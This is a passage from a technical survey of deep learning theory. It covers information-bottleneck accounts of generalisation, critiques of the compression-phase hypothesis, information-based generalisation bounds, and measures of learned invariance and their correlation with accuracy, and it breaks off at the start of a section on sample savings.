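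The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, turns this trade-off into something a network can minimise:

H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

The first term falls as z becomes more informative about the label, and the second penalises all the information z holds about the input. As β approaches zero, the best representation becomes both sufficient and minimal. The first term corresponds to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but standard training has no counterpart to the second, so any pressure towards minimality must come from the architecture or the optimiser.

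Part of it can come from the architecture. If a layer z₁ feeds a layer z₂, and z₂ is still sufficient, then

I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y)

Pooling limits the information that passes between layers by shrinking them, and dropout limits it by adding noise. Stacking layers has a similar effect, because no layer can hold more information about a nuisance than the layer before it.

However, the same limit applies to information about the label, so depth alone removes useful information as readily as nuisance information. Training has to preserve sufficiency, and Achille and Soatto note that this becomes harder as networks grow.

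The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues is a counterexample to the stronger claim that good networks must lose information in their hidden layers. It classified images well, even though each image could be reconstructed from the last layer's activations. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) replies that such networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, and that the final step to a class label discards the irrelevant parts. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about losing information to one about how the network arranges it, which is closer to disentangling than to compression.

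### Information in the weights

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment showed that parameter count cannot explain generalisation. Achille and Soatto propose measuring a network's complexity by I(w;D), the information its weights w contain about the training set D. They split the expected training loss into four terms. Three add to the loss: the uncertainty in the labels themselves, what the weights fail to capture about the data distribution, and the mismatch between the network's predictions and the best predictions its weights allow. The fourth is subtracted. It is the information the weights contain about the training labels beyond what the data distribution explains, so a network can always lower its training loss by memorising.

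To remove this incentive, they add a penalty:

loss = cross-entropy on the training set + β I(w;D)

This loss predicts a sharp threshold in β for memorising random labels. A random label from ten classes carries log 10, or 2.30, nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Memorising it lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30 nats but puts 2.30 nats more into the weights, which adds 2.30β to the loss. Memorising therefore reduces the total loss only if β is below 1, whatever the architecture or the number of images.

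Nobody can compute I(w;D) exactly for a real network, so Achille and Soatto multiplied the weights by random noise, learned the noise's strength during training, and minimised an upper bound on the information left in the weights. A small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels switched near β = 1 from memorising everything to fitting almost nothing, for training sets of various sizes. An all-convolutional network and a ResNet switched at similar values on 10,000 images. With true labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

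They also measured how much information a network needs to memorise labels. With β = 0.1 and 30,000 images, the information in the weights rose as they corrupted more of the labels. Entirely random labels added about 3 nats per image, not far above the 2.30 that each label contains. Information in the weights therefore differs between the true-label and random-label networks, although their parameter count is the same. As they increased the information in the all-convolutional network's weights, its test error fell and then rose, as in the classical picture of complexity. When they widened the network instead, its test error levelled off.

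The position of the switch is less surprising than it looks, since the penalty determines when memorising a label is worthwhile. It is more informative that real networks came close to the theoretical optimum and that memorising a label took about as much information as the theory implies. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Achille and Soatto argue that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, implicitly limits the information in the weights. They also prove that flat minima allow weights with little information. This evidence is indirect, and because their formula contains an arbitrary constant, it gives no numerical guarantee about test error.

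The last step leads from the weights to the activations. For one layer z = Wx, with noise of strength α on the weights, the information per unit lies between g(α) and g(α) + c, where

g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α))

and c is at most 1 and shrinks as the number of inputs grows. (The quantity includes a measure of dependence between the units, so less of it also means more independent units.) The lower limit g is 0.23 nats at α = 1 and 1.18 nats at α = 0.1, so noisier weights, which hold less information about the training set, also pass on less about the input. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs, which neighbouring pixels are not, and the extension to many layers can be far from tight.

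Achille and Soatto's experiments still support the result. They covered MNIST digits with ten small squares in random places, trained classifiers with different values of β, and had a second network estimate how much each representation revealed about the squares. The squares were independent of the digit by design, so they were true nuisances, not spurious features. As the information in the weights fell, so did the information about the squares, while the information about the digit stayed constant. In a similar test on photographs of faces, they trained another network to rebuild each face from its representation. With a stronger penalty, the rebuilt faces kept the person's sex, expression and hair colour but had new backgrounds and hairstyles.

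### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for compression in ordinary training. They trained a small fully connected network, whose layers narrow from 12 units to 2, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. For each layer Z, they tracked its information about the input, I(X;Z), and about the label, I(Z;Y). Both rose at first, but I(X;Z) then fell over a much longer phase, although the loss has no term for compression. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

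Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original network's tanh units, whose outputs flatten out near −1 and 1. When they replaced these with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), the compression phase disappeared, but the network still generalised well. Larger networks on MNIST behaved the same way.

Compression and generalisation can each occur without the other. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. Two linear networks showed no compression, but one generalised acceptably and the other overfitted badly. Tanh networks also compressed when every update used the full training set, which removes the randomness that had been proposed as the cause of compression.

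Saxe and colleagues found more support for invariance in another experiment, in which they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the whole input rose throughout training, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while it was still learning to use the relevant ones. A network can therefore learn to ignore nuisances while I(X;Z) grows. This is consistent with the minimality theorem, which puts only an upper limit on nuisance information, but it makes I(X;Z) a poor way to detect invariance.

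### Measuring information without noise

Saxe and colleagues traced the compression phase to the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information. To estimate I(X;Z), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. For a tanh unit with a single weight and a normally distributed input of standard deviation 1, about 9% of inputs land in the two outermost bins when the weight is 1, and about 87% when it is 10. As the weight grows further, the bin indicates little more than the sign of the input, so the measured information falls towards one bit. A ReLU unit sends half of its inputs to zero but spreads the other half over more bins as the weight grows, so its measured information keeps rising.

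The network itself has no bins, and without them I(X;Z) is either infinite or constant in most deterministic networks. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) credits this argument to Goldfeld and colleagues. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, for example, I(X;Z) is exactly 12 bits as long as no two patterns produce identical activations, no matter how training changes the weights. The binned value fell in the original plots because more inputs came to share bins, so the fall reflects how tightly the activations cluster. The binned value also depends on bin width, and Saxe and colleagues give linear networks that compute the same function but have different values.

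Results from better estimators have not supported the original claim. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the estimator to each network's range of activations and found no significant correlation between compression in the hidden layers and accuracy. Compression in the last layer, which outputs the class probabilities, did correlate with accuracy. That correlation may mostly reflect good performance, since when a classifier confidently predicts the right class, its output carries almost no information beyond the label.

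### A compressed encoder that memorises

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

for n training examples. The reasoning is that a representation with I(X;Z) bits sorts inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups, and the readout has to learn only one label per group. The flaw, as Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain, is that this treats the encoder (the layers that compute Z) as if someone had fixed it before seeing the data.

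Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an encoder which memorises the training set can still produce a compressed representation. In a simple version with two equally common classes, the encoder looks up each training image in a memorised list and outputs its class, 0 or 1. It outputs 0 for every other image. The representation holds at most one bit, so with 50,000 training images the conjecture would guarantee, at 95% confidence, a gap below 0.8 percentage points between the training error and the error on new images. In fact the training error is zero and the error on new images is about 50%.

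### Bounds that count the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues first proved a corrected version of the conjecture for an encoder that is independent of the training data, such as one trained earlier on a different dataset. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

gap ≲ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n]

The information now enters linearly rather than as an exponent, so 10 surplus bits contribute about 10 rather than 1,024. The only information term in the bound is I(X;Z|Y), the information Z carries about the input beyond the label. If Z is sufficient, this equals I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), the quantity that limits nuisance information in Achille and Soatto's theorem. The bound therefore gives a rigorous link between minimality and generalisation for frozen representations.

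When the same data train the encoder, the bound needs a second term:

gap ≲ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n]

where I(φ;S) is the information that the encoder φ holds about the training set S. The look-up encoder stores the whole training set, so this term grows in proportion to n and the bound stops shrinking. The bound holds at every layer, and the best layer gives the guarantee. Deeper layers usually hold less about the input, but computing them takes more weights, which hold more about the training set.

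Kawaguchi and colleagues also addressed the arbitrary choice of bins. The bound still holds for binned activations if one adds twice the largest change in the loss caused by binning. Coarser bins lower the information but increase this added term.

They tested the bound by measuring how well its terms correlated with the generalisation gap. In 216 small models that sorted points into five classes, with I(X;Z) held roughly constant, I(X;Z|Y) had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap. Adding the weight term raised this to 0.41, a negligible improvement. They then trained 540 ResNets on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the table, the loss gap is the difference between test and training loss. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman correlation compares only the networks' rankings.

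| Estimated quantity | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z given Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| I(X;Z given Y), lowest layer value | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Both terms, lowest layer value | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The combined quantity is best in every column, as the theory suggests, but for ranking networks it barely improves on the average of I(X;Z|Y) alone. These networks are deterministic, so the researchers had to add noise to the activations for the analysis, and the correlations depended on how they chose the noise's strength. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap, not the only one, so the invertible network does not contradict their account.

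*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives bounds on the generalisation gap that include a similar term for the information lost through layers that cannot be inverted.

### Synergy as a substitute

Westphal and colleagues tried a different repair, replacing the troublesome I(X;Z) with a term based on synergy. Synergy is the information about a target that features provide only in combination. For N features, their measure is

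I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(all features except i; Y) + I(feature i; Y)]

Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Each bit alone gives no information about the label, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If both bits are copies of the label, the measure is −1 bit, because the bits are redundant.

With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found a compression phase with all five activation functions they tested, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed one only with tanh. This makes the two-phase account more general, but it is not evidence that compression causes generalisation.

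Westphal and colleagues' experiment with ResNets of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, on CIFAR-10 is more relevant. They estimated synergy, the extent to which a network's predictions depend on the combination of image content and random cropping or mirroring. Networks with more synergy had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.79, but differences in depth could explain both. The theoretical argument also assumes that lower sensitivity to noise means better generalisation, and Tomasini and colleagues' results with convolutional networks contradict this for pixel noise. Westphal and colleagues still use bins for their estimates, because better estimators would be too slow to run throughout training.

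### Predicting labels before training on them

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid estimating mutual information altogether. They imagine that Alice sends Bob the training labels in as few bits as possible. Both have the images and the same training program. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the training set into about 40 blocks of growing size.
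2. Code the labels of the first block as if all classes were equally likely, which costs 3.32 bits per label for ten classes.
3. Train the network on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to code the next block. A label to which the network gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
4. Repeat until no labels remain, and add up the bits.
5. Subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set, also in bits.

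The result is the prequential regret. Bob can repeat every training run, so he ends up with the final weights as well as the labels, and the extra bits must somehow include a description of those weights. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights, given the images and how training turns labels into weights.

The proof requires that the trained network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew the weights could assign to them. This condition can fail if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels. The proof may therefore not cover strong memorisation, the case in which the original conjecture failed. Nobody can check the condition directly.

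Yang and colleagues connect their work to Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound by showing that the encoder term I(φ;S) cannot exceed the description length of the weights. However, the connection is incomplete because the regret covers the description length when the images are already known, whereas I(φ;S) also includes what the encoder has stored about the images.

Their generalisation bound is weaker still, because it never excludes any test error. It applies to m + n examples split at random into m for training and n for testing. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. The chance that a random split separates the right answers from the wrong ones this way is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The bound rules out an outcome only if its chance is below a threshold, which is that same fraction multiplied by δ/2 and by a factor of at most 1. The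 chance of this worst case is always above the threshold, so the bound does not rule it out, however small the regret.

The case for the regret therefore rests on experiments. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the same grid of 540 ResNets as Kawaguchi and colleagues and reported results for those with training accuracy above 85%. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with both the loss gap and the error gap. The best combined quantity in the table had Pearson correlations of 0.85 and 0.76 with these gaps. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the regret's correlations across 99 networks were about as strong. Three networks with training accuracy below 25% had negative regret, so the theory does not apply to them.

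### Explaining the gap or estimating it

The regret is best understood as an estimate of the gap, which is test loss minus training loss. In step 3, the network codes each block before training on it, so every block after the first serves as a small test set. The total code length is the loss on unseen examples, averaged over networks trained on growing amounts of data. The regret is this loss minus the training loss, so it is calculated in almost the same way as the gap.

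The block sizes make the resemblance closer. With 15,000 images split into 40 blocks that grow geometrically from 100 images, the last block holds about 1,800. The network that codes it has trained on the other 13,200, as in an ordinary validation experiment. About half of the images are coded by networks that have seen at least 44% of the data. One would therefore expect the regret to correlate highly with the gap.

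The regret is also high for random labels, as it should be. No network can predict a random label in advance, so encoding each one takes at least 3.32 bits on average, and a network that then memorises them all has a regret at least that large. But the regret is high because the network predicted unseen labels badly, so it does not explain why those predictions were bad.

It is useful as an estimate because it needs no separate test set and avoids the difficulty of estimating information in thousands of dimensions. Kawaguchi and colleagues' method did not finish on the CIFAR-100 networks within 48 hours.

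An explanation would have to derive from some other property of the network that the next 1,800 labels will be predictable. Kawaguchi and colleagues' terms are better candidates because they describe the representation and the weights without using predictions on unseen examples, but they track the gap less closely and depend on the estimator. Both approaches also assume that new examples come from the training distribution. A network that relies on the background to tell cows from camels would code each new block in few bits, and its low regret would not reveal that it might misclassify cows on beaches.

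## How invariance is measured and how it tracks accuracy

We can test whether a network is invariant to rotation or lighting by changing that factor in an image and measuring how much the network's response changes. It is hard to decide what counts as a small change, because activations have no natural unit and a network that responds weakly to everything will change little however the image is altered. Measures of invariance differ mainly in which response they examine and what they compare its change with.

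### Single units

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treated each hidden unit as a detector for some feature. They scored a unit in four steps:

1. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds, or "fires" on, for 1% of random inputs.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Change each of these inputs slightly and record the share of changed inputs on which the unit still fires.
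4. Divide that share by the unit's firing rate on random inputs.

A unit that fires on every changed input scores 100. The division keeps a unit that fires on everything from looking perfectly invariant by giving it a score of only 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues used video to measure invariance to many of the changes, comparing a patch from a film shot at 60 frames per second with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, as objects shifted or turned. In autoencoders with up to three layers, invariance rose only modestly with depth, by less than a good choice of regularisation could add. In a convolutional network with pooling, the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. So even in the second layer, units fired on only about a fifth of the neighbouring frames. The study did not compare these scores with classification accuracy.

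To compare depths, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the best-scoring fifth of the units, because a good network might use some units for an object's position and others for its identity. But the method has no rule for choosing this share. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the approach assumes individual units specialise in particular invariances.

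Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, dropped the threshold. For each unit they make a table of activations with one row per image and one column per transformation, and compute

normalised variance = average variance within rows / average variance within columns

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for an upright cat and 3 for the same cat rotated, and 7 and 9 for a dog in the same two orientations. The variance across orientations of the same animal is 2, and the variance across animals in the same orientation is 18. The ratio is 2/18, or 0.11, so rotation changes the activation far less than changing the animal does. A ratio of 0 means exact invariance, and a ratio above 1 means that the transformation matters more than the choice of image. A dead unit, whose activation never changes, gives 0/0, which Quiroga and colleagues set to 1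 so that the unit doesn't count as invariant.

Variance suits units whose activations cluster around one value. For units that respond only to some classes, Quiroga and colleagues suggest replacing the variance with the average distance between pairs of activations. If the distance is the squared difference, the two versions agree.

Quiroga and colleagues tested the measures on small convolutional networks trained with increasingly varied transformations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which should make the networks more invariant. The normalised variance fell as expected, mostly in the fully connected layers, while Goodfellow and colleagues' score often moved the wrong way. This favours the normalised variance, but Quiroga and colleagues estimated the 1% threshold for the older score from a normal distribution to save memory, which may have made that score perform worse.

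Both measures score units one at a time, so they can't show whether the readout uses the variation they detect. The two units that swap activations when an image is mirrored would both appear sensitive, although the prediction never changes.

### Whole representations

Kvinge and colleagues measure the movement of a whole layer's output. For a group of transformations G, such as rotations by multiples of 45°, their deviation from invariance is

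E = (1/M) × average over images x and transformations g of m(f(gx), f̂(x))

Here f̂(x) is the average output over all transformed versions of x, m is a distance, and M is the typical distance between the representations of different images. The same idea applies to feature maps and, without M, to class probabilities. The calculation doesn't use labels, so one can test whether invariance and accuracy go together without assuming that they do.

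Which network looked more invariant depended on the layer and the distance measure. Untrained networks looked more invariant than trained ones only in their class probabilities, which probably hardly respond to the image. Their hidden representations were much less invariant than those of trained networks. Kvinge and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks that have rotation built into their architecture. Both kinds classified over 98% of rotated digits correctly. The hidden representations of the networks with built-in rotation were more invariant by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity.

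In another experiment, four architectures learned to classify vessels in overhead images, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate, but their hidden representations were less invariant to rotation. Rotation is a nuisance factor in overhead images, so this is a fair counterexample to the idea that a more accurate network must be more invariant.

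The measure requires a known group of transformations, so it can't test invariance to changes of background, which mattered most in the cows and camels example.

### Predictions

A simpler measure is prediction agreement, the share of images for which the network predicts the same class before and after the transformation. It counts a drop from 51% to 49% confidence in "cat" the same as a drop from 99% to 1%.

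The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full lists of class probabilities, p before the change and q after it. With m as the average of the two lists,

JS = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i/m_i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a network's predicted class probabilities differ between an image and a transformed copy, and it is 0 when they are identical. With two classes, if rotating the image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.7, the divergence is 0.032. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the predicted class changes, but the divergence is only 0.0002. A network that is unsure about every image therefore gets a low divergence and appears very invariant, even if its predicted class often changes.

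Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed effective invariance (EI) to avoid this. If p̂ is the network's confidence in its predicted class for the original image, and p̂_t its confidence for the transformed one, then

EI = √(p̂ · p̂_t) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise

If a network predicts the same class for an image and its transformed version, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the image scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The network's score is the average over all test images, and computing it requires no labels.

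EI measures confidence as well as invariance. A network whose probabilities never change scores only 0.3 if its confidence is always 0.3. Like the other measures of agreement, EI can't detect when a network ignores information it needs to classify images, so a network that gives every image the same class with full confidence scores a perfect 1.

### 150 ImageNet networks

Deng, Gould and Zheng computed EI for 150 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and networks built from fully connected layers. Of these, 100 were trained only on the standard training set, 15 were also trained on unlabelled photographs, and 35 were first trained on much larger collections. The test sets were ImageNet's validation photographs and seven shifted sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, sketches, blurred photographs, artistic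 renditions, and photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. They measured invariance to rotation by 90°, 180° and 270° and to the removal of colour.

More accurate networks had higher EI on every kind of test set. For rotation, the Pearson correlation between EI and accuracy (on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%) was above 0.9 on most sets. It was above 0.88 on the two hardest sets, the blurred and the selected photographs, where 83 networks scored below 20%. For colour removal, it was 0.900 on the validation set, 0.868 on one version of ImageNet-V2 and 0.940 on the renditions, where colour is an especially poor guide to the class.

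The Jensen-Shannon divergence tracked accuracy much less closely after a shift. On the validation set its correlation with accuracy was −0.861, close in strength to EI's 0.929 and negative because a higher divergence means less invariance. On three shifted sets its correlations were −0.173, 0.131 and −0.297, while EI's were 0.928, 0.915 and 0.910. Deng and colleagues attribute this to networks often spreading their probabilities thinly over many classes on hard images, since two nearly flat distributions are always close together.

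The pattern also held for 90 CIFAR-10 networks on three test sets, with correlations above 0.90 for rotation. For each of six networks tested on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, the corruptions that lowered EI also lowered accuracy, again with correlations above 0.90. Someone with unlabelled images from a new source could therefore use EI to choose between networks or to guess how accurate one of them will be.

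### Confidence, agreement and accuracy

Confidence by itself predicts accuracy to some extent, so EI might track accuracy because of confidence and not invariance. To check this, Deng and colleagues also scored the networks on average confidence alone and on prediction agreement alone. On the validation set, every score they tried tracked accuracy, including confidence alone, so EI's correlation there is weak evidence that invariance matters. On the shifted sets, confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy, so it can't account for EI's correlation there. EI also did better than agreement alone on those sets.

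EI can also rise without any gain in invariance, because it uses confidence. With two classes and a gap of 1 between their raw scores, the network's confidence is 0.73. Doubling the raw scores raises it to 0.88. If the transformation doesn't change the scores, EI equals the confidence, so it rises by the same amount even though every prediction stays the same. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) adapts EI to networks that outline structures in medical images. It notes that confidence may be unreliable on data from a new source, so it adds versions that use only the predicted outlines.

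A deeper difficulty is that accuracy can produce agreement. If a network classifies 90% of the original images and 80% of the rotated ones correctly, it must get at least 70% of the images right in both versions, and its predictions agree on those. Any network that is good at both tasks will therefore look invariant, whatever its representation is like. This seems especially relevant to Deng and colleagues' rotations, because ImageNet contains few upside-down dogs, and recognising one is more like coping with an unfamiliar image than ignoring a familiar nuisance factor. I expect EI partly measures how well a network handles unusual inputs in general.

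Later work suggests that one can predict accuracy without transforming images. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024) uses only class probabilities to rank classifiers by their accuracy on shifted data. Its score accounts for how the probabilities of different classes vary together and was more stable across test sets than the average top probability.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 such scores and found that the best ones combine confidence with dispersity, meaning how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Their most reliable score was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per image, rescaled to a maximum of 1. A network that sorts 100 images into ten classes with full confidence, ten images in each class, scores 1. A network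 that puts all 100 in one class with full confidence scores 0.32, yet both have an average confidence of 1 and could have an EI of 1. The comparison did not include EI, so it doesn't show whether testing for invariance adds anything to a good score based on ordinary predictions.

### Smooth deformations and random noise

In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) deformed images in a way that hardly ever changes their labels. They used diffeomorphisms, which are smooth deformations that can be undone, like the stretching of a rubber sheet. To generate random ones, they added up sine waves of random strength to set how far each pixel moved, then scaled the displacements so that pixels near the centre moved by about one pixel. The edges of the image stayed fixed.

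Their measure divides a network's sensitivity to these deformations by its sensitivity to noise of the same size:

R_f = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

Here τx is the deformed image, and η is a random change to the pixels, equal in size to the average change that deformation makes. "Typical" means the median over test images and over random deformations or noise. Doubling all the class scores leaves the ratio the same, because the scale of the outputs cancels.

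Before training, R_f was close to 1 for every architecture, so deformations and noise disturbed the output about equally. Training on the full datasets lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the decrease spread across the layers. In fully connected networks, R_f rose above 1 during training. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested.

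Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, five times each from different starting weights, and measured R_f on 500 test images per network. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and test error was 0.97, and the errors lay close to

test error ≈ 0.2 × √R_f

A network with R_f = 0.01 should thus have an error of about 2%, and one with R_f = 1 an error of about 20%. Depth and shortcut connections between layers were much weaker predictors of a network's position on this line.

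This relationship is tight, but R_f can halve either because the network becomes half as sensitive to deformation or because it becomes twice as sensitive to noise, with the other sensitivity unchanged. To separate these effects, Petrini and colleagues divided each sensitivity by the typical distance between the outputs for two different images, then correlated each result with test error.

| Dataset | Sensitivity to deformation | Sensitivity to noise | R_f |
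|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the denominator of R_f (sensitivity to noise) predicts error better than the numerator (sensitivity to deformation). More accurate networks were more sensitive to noise, as Tomasini and colleagues also found. The well-known correlation of 0.97 is the highest in the table, and on house numbers, sensitivity to deformation alone predicted error better than R_f did. On Tiny ImageNet, the simplest networks failed to train, which narrowed the range of errors and probably lowered the correlations. When Petrini and colleagues gave two architectures more training data, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell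 in others. A low R_f therefore doesn't mean that a network has become more stable to deformation in absolute terms.

Petrini and colleagues argue that the denominator rises because the network learns invariance. Suppose the label depends only on an image's first coordinate, and two training points with opposite labels lie at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 10), about 10 units apart. A network that uses both coordinates can change its output gradually over that distance. For a network that ignores the second coordinate, the points are only 0.2 apart, so its output has to change about 50 times as steeply. This steep boundary extends all along the second coordinate, including places with no training data. That makes the network more accurate but also more sensitive to random noise, which sometimes pushes an input across the boundary.

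The argument is plausible and explains why the ratio might be a better guide than either part. However, it concerns a toy problem, and no experiment in the study changes R_f alone to test whether accuracy also changes. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* extends these relative measures to other transformations and reports that deep convolutional networks acquire the invariances gradually from layer to layer, whereas shallow networks do not learn them.

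### Other measures of the same link

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, used a different measure on 410 pretrained image classifiers. They shift an image by a tiny fraction of a pixel and compute how fast the output changes:

error = average of ‖d/dt f(x shifted by t)‖² at t = 0, divided by the number of outputs

An inner layer's activations should move with the image, so they are shifted back before being compared. The shifts are tiny because shifts by whole pixels can miss aliasing entirely. Aliasing happens when a layer stores its activations on a grid too coarse to represent fine detail, which then appears as false coarse detail and doesn't move correctly with the image.

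Networks with lower error under shifts had higher test accuracy, and the same was true for rotation and shearing. Two older measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels gave similar trends. Convolutional networks are designed to handle shifts, but they handled them no better than transformers of the same accuracy. These results support the general link between invariance and accuracy on a larger set of networks than Deng and colleagues used, with a measure that has no explicit confidence term. But the measure does not compare the error with the distance between different images, so a network that responded weakly to everything would also have a small error.

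*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that equivariance was linked to accuracy for only some transformations. Ranking six ImageNet models by how well the final part of the network handled shifts gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. How well the features before the last pooling step rotated with the image had little correlation with accuracy. Six models is a very small sample. The rotation result needn't conflict with the strong correlation Deng and colleagues found, because EI measures only the network's final prediction, which can stay the same when the image is rotated even if the internal features don't rotate neatly.

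### More data improves both

Training on more images tends to raise both accuracy and invariance, which could produce a correlation even if neither affects the other. In Deng and colleagues' study, networks trained with extra data generally had higher EI and higher accuracy. On the two hardest test sets, most networks trained only on ImageNet were scattered at the low end, while those with extra data formed the linear trend. The high correlations on these test sets therefore depend heavily on the difference in training data.

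This objection applies less to Petrini and colleagues, who trained nearly all of their 15 architectures on the same 50,000 images. Only the best EfficientNets, a family of compact convolutional networks, started from ImageNet weights. The amount of data still matters within one architecture. Networks needed about 1,000 images before R_f began to fall, and for ResNets it then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images.

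Interventions aimed at invariance have had mixed results. Gruver and colleagues found that adding a blurring step to a ResNet-50 to prevent some aliasing reduced its shift error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced it more. One of those recipes relied on MixUp and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to shifting an image. Some of the invariance in accurate networks is therefore probably a by-product of whatever made them accurate.

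Deng and colleagues compared 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with strong augmentation, which artificially alters the training images, with three trained on more real images. Both groups fell on the usual line relating EI to accuracy on the validation set and on the renditions. On the photographs selected to fool ResNet-50, the augmented networks fell off the line, while the three trained on more real images stayed on it. Three networks are too few to be conclusive, but the comparison suggests that gaining invariance through augmentation doesn't guarantee the accuracy that usually comes with it.

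Invariance also weakens away from the training data. Gruver and colleagues found that networks handled shifts less consistently on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and less consistently still on tissue slides and photographs of retinas. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. A score measured on familiar images therefore overstates how invariant the network will be on very different data.

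## How many examples an invariance saves

The correlation between invariance and accuracy does not show how much invariance contributes to generalisation. We can use theory to answer the simpler question of how many examples a network would save if it already ignored a nuisance factor. Most networks also need examples to learn to ignore it.

### The gain from averaging

Suppose that rotating an image by a quarter turn never changes the correct output f*(x). The four rotations form a group G of size |G| = 4. Any predictor f becomes invariant if we average its outputs over the group:

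f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over every g in G

If the four rotations of each image are equally common, the average squared errors satisfy

E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f − f̄)²]

The cross term vanishes because f̄ − f* is the same for every rotation of an image, while f − f̄ sums to zero over the rotations. Averaging therefore lowers the squared error by exactly the variance of f over the rotations. For example, if the correct output is 1 and f gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 for the four rotations, its average squared error is 0.21. The averaged predictor gives 0.6 every time, so its squared error is 0.16, which is lower by 0.05, the variance of the four outputs.

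A learner that is invariant from the start also needs fewer examples. Suppose the only possible images are the four rotations of 250 basic ones, 1,000 in all, and the labels are numbers with noise of variance σ². A learner that stores the average label for each image gets about n/1,000 labels per image from n examples, so its squared error is about 1,000σ²/n. An invariant learner pools the labels of all four rotations, which reduces the error to about 250σ²/n, so it needs only a quarter as many examples to reach the same error.

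### How the saving grows with the group

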